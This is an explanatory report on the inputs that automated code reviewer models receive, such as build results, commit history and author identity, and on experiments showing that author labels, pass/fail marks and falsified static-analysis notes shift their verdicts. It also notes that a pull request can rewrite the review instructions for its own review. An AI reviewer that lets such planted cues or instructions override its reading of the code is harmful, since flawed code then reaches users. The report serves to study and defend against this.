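# Withholding build results, commit history and author identity from automated code reviewers

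## What an automated code reviewer is shown

An automated code reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change to a program and judges whether the change is sound. Programmers have long reviewed each other's changes before adding them to the shared code, both to catch defects early and to ensure that more than one person knows how the code works. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting platform GitHub, now accounts for more than one in five code reviews there, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs its own reviewer on nearly every change its engineers propose, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

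A reviewer model is a language model that reviews code, with or without tools for looking things up. It is rarely given only the code. Often it is also told whether the automated tests passed, how the change came about and who wrote it, and any of these can shift its verdict. Anyone who builds or tests a reviewer model therefore has to decide which of them to include.

### One pull request, from submission to merge

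Take an online shop that offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer who spent exactly 50 euros complains about having paid for shipping. A developer, Mara, finds the line `if total > 50` and changes it to `if total >= 50`. The lines that a change removes and adds are its diff, and here there is one of each. Mara saves the edit as a commit: a snapshot of the project which the version-control program Git stores with a message, dates, and the name and email address of an author. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her work into the main code, and gives it a title and a short description. (GitLab, a rival platform, uses the name "merge request".)

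The submission starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program and runs its tests. One old test still expects a shipping charge at 50 euros, so the run fails. Mara corrects the test in a second commit and the next run passes. GitHub displays this pass or fail result, called the CI status, beside each commit, so the red mark on Mara's first attempt stays visible next to the green one. A project can require certain checks to pass on the latest commit before anyone can merge, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. A green mark does not always mean that the tests passed, because GitHub counts a skipped job as a success and anyone with write access to the repository can set the state of a check, as GitHub's *About status checks* explains.

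The reviewer model receives the diff and whatever else the team's software supplies, and returns comments, a verdict or both. This change is defective, although the edited line is correct and CI passes. The file that prints invoices has its own copy of the comparison, which still uses the old `>`, so the checkout page now offers free shipping but the invoice charges for it. No test covers the invoice.

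The weight of the verdict depends on the product. Anthropic's *Code Review* always posts a neutral result, which never blocks a merge. Copilot's reviews do not count as approvals by default, but GitHub now offers a preview setting that lets Copilot's approval satisfy a project's approval rule as a colleague's would. The merge decision is made by a person or set by a rule, based on the verdict, the CI status and any other approvals. If the decision is no, Mara revises the change and the cycle starts again. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of review and revision, repeated until the change is fit to merge.

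Metadata is everything attached to Mara's change other than the code: her name, the dates, the commit messages, the description, the CI status and the comments. The review packet is everything the reviewer model can read during one review, including what its tools return, so it can be much larger than the prompt.

### Six routes into the review packet

The most direct route is the prompt, which the team's software puts together before the model starts. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an account of OpenAI's code reviewer, reports that most early reviewers received little more than a diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. Such reviews are fast, and a builder can hide the author's name by leaving it out of the prompt. But a reviewer restricted to Mara's diff could not find the faulty invoice. When OpenAI's team gave a GPT-5 model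 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. These are good reasons to open the other routes, but they bring in metadata along with the useful context.

Files in the repository are one such route. Several products read instructions for the reviewer from them. Anthropic's reads `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`, and OpenAI's follows the review guidelines in `AGENTS.md`, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the rules for its own review. Ordinary files also carry metadata. A changelog, a list of maintainers or a comment such as `TODO(mara)` can name the author even if the prompt does not.

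A reviewer model can read a project's history with version-control commands if it has permission to run them and a copy of the repository that includes the history. `git log` prints each commit's author, date and message, and `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* documents a workflow in which one step fetches a local copy of the repository, but a model started with a plain-text prompt has no command-line access until the team grants it.

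The hosting platform's own interface is the richest source. GitHub publishes a server that lets models query the platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In October 2025, GitHub merged six of the server's functions into a single tool, `pull_request_read`, which returns a pull request's diff, files, status, reviews and review comments (GitHub, 2025). The server's default set of tools includes those for pull requests and for looking up users, but leaves out the "actions" group, which provides detailed CI runs and job logs (GitHub, 2026). A reviewer with the default set therefore can't fetch the logs, but can still fetch the pass or fail mark through `pull_request_read`. In Anthropic's workflow, the permission line `actions: read` lets Claude read CI results on pull requests.

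A reviewer that can browse the web may also find withheld information there. If a project is public, so are its pull request pages, which show the discussion and whether each check passed or failed. By default, GitHub gives Copilot's reviewer a server for Playwright, a program that operates a browser. Administrators can use firewall rules to restrict which addresses the reviewer reaches, and they can see which tools a given review called in GitHub's session logs.

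Withheld information can also reach a reviewer through its training data, and no setting can prevent this. Khan and colleagues point out that language models learn from vast collections of code that include commit messages and review discussions. A model cannot have read about a pull request that Mara opened this morning, but it may well have learned something about a well-known contributor. If a pull request is public and three years old, the model may have been trained on its review discussion.

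### What three deployed reviewers receive

Atlassian's reviewer has the shortest list of inputs. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the full list: instructions and review guidelines, the pull request's title and description, the summary and description of the linked issue in Jira (Atlassian's task tracker), and the code change. The list does not include CI status or the author's identity. Atlassian deployed this design in more than 1,900 of its own repositories, where it produced over 54,000 comments. The review is still not blind, because a developer can write "all tests pass" or their own name in the pull request's description.

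Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, which the internet network company built for its own engineers. A coordinating model receives the merge request's metadata, comments, earlier review findings, paths to the diff files and any custom instructions. It then starts up to seven specialised reviewers, for areas such as security and performance, which can open source files and search the codebase as they choose. The coordinator neither sees nor controls which tools they use. When an engineer pushes a fix, the next review starts with the full text of the previous one and the engineer's replies, and a reply of "won't fix" closes the finding. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026 the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 each, so in most reviews the model was shown one of its own earlier verdicts.

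Copilot has broad access to information. It analyses the entire repository and can query GitHub through the MCP server, which is on unless an administrator turns it off. What it reads also depends partly on the pull request, because it is more likely to use an outside source when the description mentions one, such as an issue number. Two reviews under identical settings can therefore draw on different information. To find out whether Copilot knew the CI status during a review, one has to read the log of that session, whereas for Atlassian's reviewer it is enough to read the prompt.

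### Three uses of a reviewer

All three products review each new change before it is merged, when nobody yet knows whether it is sound. The CI status is evidence that the team has even when it is withheld from the model.

A reviewer model can also grade AI-written code, either to train the model that wrote it or to steer an agent while it works. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a product with both a grader and a live check. A critic model scores a coding agent's run before the agent has pushed any code, and a low score can stop the run or trigger another attempt. A separate reviewer then examines every pull request. At the critic's stage there is no pull request, and so no CI status, and the author is always a machine. *Aletheia* (2026) trains models to judge code without running it and uses their verdicts in place of test results, on the grounds that runnable code with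 test cases is scarce and impractical to write by hand at scale.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the grader used in training and the deployed reviewer should be different models. False alarms are more acceptable in training, where missed errors matter more, and the grader can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from incomplete descriptions, and developers stop reading its comments if it is often wrong.

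A benchmark tests the reviewer itself. SWR-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Khan and colleagues' survey, consists of 1,000 manually verified GitHub pull requests with full project context, and it scores a generated review on whether it covers the issues on a prepared list. These pull requests are finished, so each carries a record of how it ended. Evidence that would be legitimate in a live review may be leakage in a benchmark, where leakage is information in the review packet that reveals the right answer without any judgment of the code.

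### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A hypothetical benchmark has 200 items, 40 defective and 160 sound, and a reviewer model flags or passes each one.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

Recall is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags (here 30 of 40, or 75%). The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags (24 of 160, or 15%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective (30 of 54, or about 56%). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound items that it passes, which is (75% + 85%) / 2 = 80%.

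Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 83%. That is only three percentage points above the 80% a reviewer would score by passing every item, since 160 of the 200 items are sound. Passing every item would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Precision depends on the mix of items, which makes it treacherous to carry over from a benchmark to live use. Give the same reviewer 100 defective and 100 sound items and it flags 75 and 15 of them, so its precision rises to 83% although its judgment is no better than before. Precision is nonetheless what developers notice. Trębacz and colleagues put the value of posting a finding as

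P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a finding takes one unit of effort and a false alarm does harm equal to two more. If 56% of findings are correct, a correct finding must save more than 3.4 units to make posting worthwhile. If 83% are correct, it must save more than 1.6.

In live use, nobody can count the defects a reviewer missed, because nobody noticed them. Companies instead measure how often developers act on its comments. At Atlassian, 38.7% of the model's comments led to a code change, compared with 44.45% of human comments. OpenAI's figure for its own reviewer is 52.7%. These figures are rough proxies for precision and don't measure recall, which is one reason benchmarks matter so much for judging a reviewer and why a leak in one does so much harm.

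### Weighing a signal or combining it afterwards

A team that hides the CI status from its reviewer model can still use that status itself, for instance by requiring both passing CI and a clean review before merging. Anthropic publishes the number of findings at each severity in a form that a team's own CI can read for such a rule. Showing the model the status can lead the team to overestimate the chance of a defect when it combines the two results. In the table, 40 items are defective and 160 are sound, so the odds of a defect start at 1 to 4. The model flags 75% of defective items and 15% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 4. Suppose failed tests are three times as common among defective items as among sound ones. If the model judged the code alone, and its mistakes are unrelated to the test failures, the team can multiply the odds by three for a flagged item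 that also failed its tests. That gives 15 to 4, or a 79% chance of a defect. If the model flagged the item because it saw the failure, this calculation counts the failure twice, and 79% is too high.

That is an argument for combining the test result with the verdict afterwards, but it reduces the result to pass or fail. A log that identifies the failing line can lead a model to a defect it would otherwise have missed, and combining the result with the verdict afterwards cannot recover that defect. A team can also use authorship without showing it to the model, by sending every newcomer's change to a second human reader. For each signal, the team therefore has to decide whether the reviewer model should weigh it while reading the code or whether to combine it with the verdict afterwards.

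## How information outside the code changes the verdict

One way to measure how a signal affects a reviewer model's verdict is to show the model the same code twice and change only the signal. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, did this on a large scale for vulnerability detection, the part of code review that looks for flaws an attacker could exploit. They varied the code's supposed author, the wording of the task in the prompt, and the supposed findings of an earlier check.

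### One function, thirteen prompts

The main test set comes from PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real projects. Each of its 435 test pairs consists of a vulnerable function and the same function after the fix, so a good reviewer flags the first and passes the second. A further 1,242 Java and 970 Python functions come from CleanVul. All are vulnerable, so they give a recall but no false positive rate.

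The eight models tested were five with openly available weights (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model was given one function at a time and returned a yes or no, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words. A neutral prompt contained only the instruction to "identify whether it is safe or vulnerable". The other twelve prompts came in six pairs, each with a reassuring and an alarming version.

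| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author, security record | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero (a well-known team of vulnerability hunters) | A newly hired junior developer, fresh from university |
| Author, performance record | A long-time contributor with thousands of merged patches that made the program faster | A first-time contributor whose last attempt elsewhere failed because it was inefficient |
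| Task, consequences | Recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a damaging breach |
| Task, goal | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
| Earlier check, explicit verdict | An automated security analysis marked the code SAFE | The analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier check, outcome only | The code passed the pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |

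Shahriar and colleagues invented these statements, and every function appeared with both versions of each, so the statements carried no information about which functions were vulnerable. Nothing in the models' input showed this.

The main measure is the recall gap, which is recall under the alarming version minus recall under the reassuring one. Llama 3.3, for example, flagged 52% of the vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt, 28% when the prompt mentioned a SAFE mark and 69% when it mentioned a VULNERABLE mark, a recall gap of 41 percentage points on identical code. A model that follows the cue should have a positive gap, while a negative gap means the model moved against the cue.

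### Which models moved, and in which direction

These are the recall gaps, in percentage points, for the author and check cues on the C and C++ functions. An asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| Model | Author, security | Author, performance | SAFE or VULNERABLE | Passed or did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | +12.6 | +20.9 | +9.2 | +9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +45.9 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
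| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +17.5 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +21.6 | +11.2 | +27.7 | +9.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.5 | −9.4 | +21.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +1.1* | −9.3 | −0.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7* | −0.4* | +28.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +0.0* | +4.3 | +7.8 |

The description of the code's author changed the verdicts of all five open models substantially and those of the commercial models very little. In four of the five open models, the author's performance record had a larger effect than the security record, which is odd because a history of slow code is hardly evidence of a security flaw.

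It also matters which half of a pair does the work. With the security description, most of the gap in the Llama models, DeepSeek and Mistral came from trust in the senior author. Crediting the code to the principal engineer lowered their recall by 7 to 17 points from the neutral level, whereas crediting it to the junior developer raised it by 7 at most. A team that hid only unflattering facts about its authors would leave most of this effect in place. (With the performance description the balance tipped the other way. In Mistral, the failed newcomer raised recall by 15 points and the productive veteran lowered it by 10.)

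The closest thing in the experiment to CI status is the wording "passed" or "did not pass", although the prompt described security checks rather than a build or an ordinary test run. Seven of the eight models flagged more vulnerable functions after a failed check than after a passed one. Shahriar and colleagues compared this wording with the explicit verdicts "SAFE" and "VULNERABLE" in five of the models that followed both. Replacing "SAFE" with "passed" cut the average effect on recall from 11 points to 4, while replacing "VULNERABLE" with "did not pass" left it at 8. On this evidence, a bare failure status affects a model as much as an explicit finding of a vulnerability, but a bare pass status affects it much less than an explicit statement that the code is safe.

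GPT-5.2 reacted against two cues. It flagged fewer vulnerable functions, about 9 points below its neutral level, when the prompt said that an analysis had already marked them vulnerable, and it caught more when a security expert had supposedly written the code. Mistral moved against the explicit verdicts but with the milder wording. The stated author seemed to make no difference to Claude's results in C and C++, but on the Java functions its recall was almost 10 points higher when the code was attributed to a principal engineer than to a junior developer. Nobody has explained these reversals, and they make it risky to predict one model's reaction from another's.

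Task wording had the largest and most consistent effect. Every model flagged more under the alarming version, with gaps from 6 points (Gemini, asked to find violations rather than verify compliance) to 36 (Llama 4, reminded of breaches rather than delays). As a share of neutral recall, the average gap was 33% for task wording, 24% for the earlier check and 18% for the author. Task wording isn't metadata that can be stripped, but a team that compares a reviewer with and without metadata has to keep the instruction identical, or differences in wording may hide the effect of the metadata.

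Across the three languages, 133 of these 144 gaps were statistically significant, and nearly all kept their direction when Shahriar and colleagues repeated the runs on a smaller sample at the models' least random setting. The cues also had more influence where the code was harder to judge. The average author gap was 17 points for flaws that a reader has to reason out, such as a possible division by zero, and 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice. This is probably because a model is less certain about the first kind, so a weak cue is enough to change its answer.

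### More flags without better judgment

Telling the models that the checks failed made them catch more vulnerabilities, but they also flagged more of the fixed functions, so the higher recall alone does not justify telling them this every time. Shahriar and colleagues compared the recall gap with the corresponding gap in false positives for all 48 combinations of model and cue pair. The two rose together almost one for one. A regression line through the points has a slope of 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.916 to 1.073.

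In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 vulnerable functions and 100 fixed ones. Given an alarming cue, it flags 90 of the vulnerable functions and 88 of the fixed ones. Given a reassuring cue, it flags 72 and 70, respectively.

| | Vulnerable, flagged | Fixed, flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming cue | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 90 / 178 = 0.51 | 51% |
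| Reassuring cue | 72 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 72 / 142 = 0.51 | 51% |

Recall and the false positive rate have both fallen by 18 points. The reassuring cue has made the reviewer more reluctant to flag code, but a flag provides exactly as much evidence of a vulnerability as before, which is almost none. A team that looked only at recall would conclude instead that the cue had damaged the reviewer. The change still matters because 18 more vulnerabilities now get through. In the experiment itself, precision on the C and C++ functions also stayed close to 0.5 for nearly every model and cue.

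Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two quantities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models and gives the standard formulas. Let H be recall and F the false positive rate, and let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

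Sensitivity (d′) is the ability to tell vulnerable code from sound code, and the criterion (c) is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before it flags something. In the example, c rises from −1.23 to −0.55, so the reviewer flags code much less readily. Its d′ is 0.11 in one case and 0.06 in the other, both close to zero, which is the value for guessing. By comparison, a reviewer that flagged 90% of vulnerable functions and 10% of fixed ones would have a d′ of 2.56.

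The formulas also show a weakness in the evidence. Suppose this able reviewer became more reluctant to flag, so that its recall fell from 90% to 72% while its d′ stayed at 2.56. Its false positive rate would fall from 10% to about 2%, a drop of 8 points compared with 18 for recall. The two rates change by the same amount only when a reviewer can barely tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones, so the slope of 0.994 reflects the models' low ability as much as the cues. Under the neutral prompt, Llama 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the fixed ones, so the cues could hardly have reduced its ability to tell them apart.

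Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that 64 of 68 models gave both functions of such a pair the same answer more often than independent guesses would. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, GPT-5.2 got both functions right in 8% of cases and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in 9%. If a model's answer depends mostly on the text the two functions share, a cue that changes the answer to one will usually change the answer to the other. Newer open models have not solved the task either. When Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, asked for a direct yes or no, accuracy was near chance, although a small classifier trained on the internal activity of one of the same models reached 60%.

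Models that could already tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones give better evidence of whether cues damage that ability. Gemini was better at this than most. After "passed" it flagged 89% of the vulnerable functions and about 74% of the fixed ones, and after "did not pass" it flagged 97% and about 90%. False positives rose twice as much as recall, but d′, which measures how well it separated the two groups, was about 0.6 both times, so only its willingness to flag changed. Claude's result is less clear. It flagged 73% and 63% under the neutral prompt, and 81% and about 80% after "did not pass", so its small margin almost disappeared. With 435 pairs this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that cues always leave ability intact.

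*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested a different task, asking models which of two programs was correct. Some runs used the same programs but added a note that the first was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. When the first program was correct, the note raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small, general-purpose open model, from 67.5% to 76.7%. When the second was correct, the note lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5%. Average accuracy over the two arrangements was 71% both with and without the note. The model therefore had a real ability to judge code, and the note shifted its preference without measurably affecting that ability. This result calls for considerable caution because the model returned a usable answer to only about 44% of the questions, but the effect is in the same direction as in the larger experiment.

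### Opposite flips that cancel out

Shahriar and colleagues found that changing the security description of the author from a principal engineer to a junior developer changed Claude's verdict on 27 of 435 vulnerable functions. Claude flagged twelve functions it had passed as the principal engineer's work, and passed fifteen it had flagged. Because most of these changes cancelled out, the net difference was three functions, a recall gap of −0.7 points. A gap that small can lead a team to conclude that its reviewer ignores the author.

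Some of those 27 may have nothing to do with the author. The models ran at a setting that allows a little randomness, so a few borderline verdicts would change even with the same prompt. To find out how many, one would have to run the identical prompt twice and count the verdicts that changed.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested how filenames affect marks on prose rather than verdicts on code. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing out of ten in four documents, changing only the filename. Each model marked every combination of document and filename 152 times. Replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" in the filename raised Gemini's mark for an exam answer by 0.24 points and lowered its mark for a book excerpt by 0.35. Averaged over all four documents, the difference was 0.05. Putting Claude's own name in the filename instead of a rival's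 changed its marks by amounts ranging from +0.75 on one document to −0.56 on another. In a follow-up with 90 machine-written texts, about 18% of the variation that labels caused in Claude's marks was the same from text to text, compared with about 63% for the other two models. An average over many documents can therefore miss most of a label's effect on Claude's marks.

Naming any author in the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag more functions, both vulnerable and safe. With no author named, it flagged 73% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions and had a false positive rate of 63%. Those figures rose to 83% and 80% when the prompt named the principal engineer, and to 82% and 78% when it named the junior developer. A comparison of the two authors alone would show only the small gap between them, so a team needs to compare both with a prompt that names nobody.

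### When a cue is real evidence

A serious objection to calling any of this bias is that junior developers may well make more mistakes, and an analysis that reports a vulnerability is often right. A careful human reviewer would take such facts into account, so a model arguably should too. Human reviewers do push back more on junior engineers' changes. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) estimates that bias against identical code could explain roughly a third of the difference seen at Google, so real differences in the work may explain much of the rest.

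Shahriar and colleagues raise the objection and make two replies. First, if a worrying cue prompted the model to inspect the code more closely, it would find nothing wrong with the fixed functions and false positives would not rise, but they rose almost as much as recall. Second, a reassuring cue often led models to pass flawed functions that they had caught under the neutral prompt, even though the cue does not remove a vulnerability.

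They also checked whether a changed verdict came with a correct diagnosis. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when they were attributed to a principal engineer. It named the real flaw in two of them, was partly right in another two and was clearly wrong in five. In one of those five, the program could crash on duplicate names in its input, but GPT-5.2 reported a nonexistent dangling pointer (a reference to memory no longer in use). The sample is tiny, and the ten-word limit left little room for a good explanation. Still, a verdict can count as a success in the recall figures even if its comment would lead a developer to look for the wrong problem.

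These replies refute the idea that the cue made the models look harder, but they are weaker against the simpler defence that the cue changes the odds that a function is vulnerable. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes how an ideal observer would use a stated base rate. Raising the share of positive cases from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which multiplies them by 16 whatever the text contains. So a perfectly rational reviewer would flag more functions, both vulnerable and sound, if it believed the checks had failed, and fewer of both if it believed they had passed. A rise in false positives therefore does not prove that the model reasoned badly.

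Other results fit this defence poorly. The performance record contains almost no information about security, yet it changed most of the open models' verdicts more than the security record did. GPT-5.2 also became less likely to flag code because an analysis had flagged it. I would not expect either result from a reviewer that was sensibly updating its odds.

Whether the shift is rational hardly matters to the decision about withholding, though, because even a rational shift leads to double counting if the team later combines the verdict with the same signal. The cues could make up for that only by helping the reviewer find the flaw, and these one-sentence cues hardly ever did. In the best of the 48 combinations, recall rose 3.6 points more than false positives, and no cue raised recall more than false positives for any of the commercial models.

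### How far the findings carry over

The models in the main experiment saw single functions, without the rest of the repository or any tools. A deployed reviewer can often open the calling code or run a test, and might then rely less on information about the author. The ten-word explanations may also have encouraged hasty judgments. The cues appeared in the task instruction, where a model may give them more weight than a name in a metadata field.

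The way the model receives the information seems to matter. In an exploratory run with one document and one model, Popov found that putting "Claude" in the filename raised Claude's mark by 0.7 points when the filename and text were part of the prompt. The same label lowered the mark by 0.3 points when the model opened an uploaded file in a different software environment. A team cannot assume that an effect measured in a bare prompt will have the same size or direction in its own product.

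All three commercial models have since been superseded. Popov's experiment shows that their successors still react to labels, but it used essays and reports. In the closest later test on code, *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) used PrimeVul pairs and eleven model configurations, many of them newer. They replaced the general cues with specific claims about the code, such as that a safety check was present or missing, and found that false assurances swayed the verdicts more than false alarms did. If the claims had only changed how readily the models flagged code, they would have moved the verdicts equally in both directions. Shahriar and colleagues' finding may therefore hold for vague cues, such as a job title or a pass mark, but not for statements that a model could verify by reading the code.

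## Build and test results

The main argument for hiding a passing CI status from the reviewer model is that the test result may otherwise count twice. Many teams already merge a change only if it has passed its tests. If the pass also makes the reviewer more lenient, a clean review partly repeats the test result, even though the team treats it as a second opinion. The argument's strength depends on how much the pass sways the model and whether the reviewer can find defects that the tests miss.

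### A pass that counts twice

Suppose a team's tests stop 120 of 200 defective changes. A reviewer that sees only the code catches 60% of the remaining 80, so 32 reach the main code. If seeing "all tests passed" lowers its catch rate to 45%, 44 get through, over a third more, even though the code and tests are the same.

Some leniency is rational, because a pass lowers the odds of a defect, here from 1:4 to 1:10 (assuming that every sound change passes). Leniency also reduces false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 15% of the 800 sound changes when it judges the code alone, it raises 120 false alarms. If the pass leaves its d′ (its ability to tell defective code from sound code) unchanged, the same shift that lowers recall from 60% to 45% reduces the false alarms to about 63. Some teams would accept missing 12 more defects to avoid 57 false alarms, but they could make that trade explicitly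 by instructing the reviewer to report only what it is surer of. If they rely on the passing result instead, they don't know how much the model has adjusted, and the adjustment may change with the next model.

The 15-point drop in the example is probably too pessimistic for a bare pass mark. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the statement that code had passed its pre-merge checks cost five models an average of 4 points of recall, which here would leave about 35 defects instead of 32. There is also a null result. Zhan and colleagues (2026) told two models that all tests had passed and found no significant effect on their judgments, according to Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*

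The case for hiding test results is clearest when the reviewer's job is to check the tests themselves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses a model to judge whether proposed fixes resolve the issues. The model is given the maintainers' fix and test changes, but is not shown whether the proposed fix passed, because it could then simply repeat the result it is supposed to check.

### Defects that both checks miss

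The example assumes that the reviewer is as good at finding the 80 defects that the tests miss as the other 120. If the tests and the reviewer tend to miss the same defects, the reviewer finds fewer of those 80, and lulling it does less harm. In the table below, the reviewer catches 60% of all 200 defects in the first two rows, and being lulled reduces its catches by a quarter, as in the drop from 60% to 45%.

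| Overlap between what the tests and the reviewer miss | Share of the 80 that the reviewer catches | Defects merged | Defects merged if the pass lulls the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 60% | 32 | 44 |
| Partial | 30% | 56 | 62 |
| Complete | 0% | 80 | 80 |

Hiding the passing result prevents six missed defects instead of twelve if the overlap is partial, and none if it is complete. With complete overlap, the team would do better to write more tests.

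Defects that tests miss seem to be hard for reviewers to catch too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in which a model writes a patch to fix each issue and tests decide whether it counts as solved. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that a stricter set of tests rejects 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 best coding agents. They took 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, that had all passed the original tests. Based on the stricter tests and their own check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, could read the whole repository and write and run tests. At high effort they still accepted 45%, 49% and 51% of the wrong patches, respectively, and at low effort they accepted between 65% and 78%.

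The six models in Farrag's experiment, by contrast, accepted only about 1% of 612 buggy programs, all of which failed their tests. This difference is weaker evidence of overlap than it looks, because Farrag's programs were short functions and the Django patches were changes to a large project, so difficulty may explain most of it. Measuring overlap properly would require giving the same reviewer both kinds of defect from the same project. Some of the apparent misses are also disputable, because the issues behind 32 of the 55 wrong Django patches may never have asked for the behaviour that the stricter tests check.

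Overlap is especially likely when one author writes both the code and the test. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, where the `__isnull` option was supposed to reject anything except true and false. A coding agent added a guard that rejects any value `not in (True, False)` and wrote its own test. The guard looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through and the official test fails. An author who does not think of that case will also leave it out of the test, and a reviewer reading the diff may easily miss it too.

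However, the overlap is far from complete. The wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' sample had all passed their tests, and Opus at high effort rejected 55% of them. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a model that judges patches against a list of criteria that human experts correct once for each bug. When the model called a patch invalid, it was right 94% of the time, and one proposed use is to discard wrong patches that pass the test for the original bug. A reviewer can therefore catch errors that the tests miss, and a team has reason to protect that ability.

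### Assurances that end the search

Models tend to respond differently to assurances, such as a passing test, than to alarms, such as a failing one. The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and Gao, although their assurances and alarms came from static analysis, which examines code without running it, rather than from CI. Their analyser lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, such as reading from an array, and notes which checks protect each one. Liu and Gao falsified some of these notes. For example, one false note stated that line 12 checked that a number was not negative, when line 12 contained only `return -1;`.

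Liu and Gao's full study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 verdicts. On the main set of 187 pairs, they compared six conditions, some of which applied to only some of the functions.

| Notes supplied with the function | Number of functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Every note from the analyser, all true | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the repair touches | 189 |
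| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurance: the function is vulnerable, and the notes state that the missing check exists | 83 |
| False alarm: the function is repaired, and the notes state that the check is missing | 97 |

True notes hardly helped. Adding all of them raised the accuracy of two DeepSeek configurations by two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adding only the notes about the right operations raised accuracy by up to six points, which could also be due to chance.

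False assurances had a larger effect. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a later round with seven new models, recall fell significantly for four, and the two worst affected, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, each lost 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They helped the DeepSeek chat model, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes.

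The models' written answers suggest why. Given an alarm that a check is missing, a model typically goes to the line in question, finds the check and dismisses the alarm. Given an assurance, it tends to repeat it as a fact and move on to something else. The DeepSeek chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances, yet when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim, it refuted 79% and 76% of them. So it was able to see through most of the assurances but seldom tried. (One of the eleven, Qwen-Plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.)

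Raw accuracy can hide this pattern, because a model that already flags nearly everything can't flag much more after an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations. Across the seven new models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. The difference between the two shifts was 0.16 on a scale from −2 to 2 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

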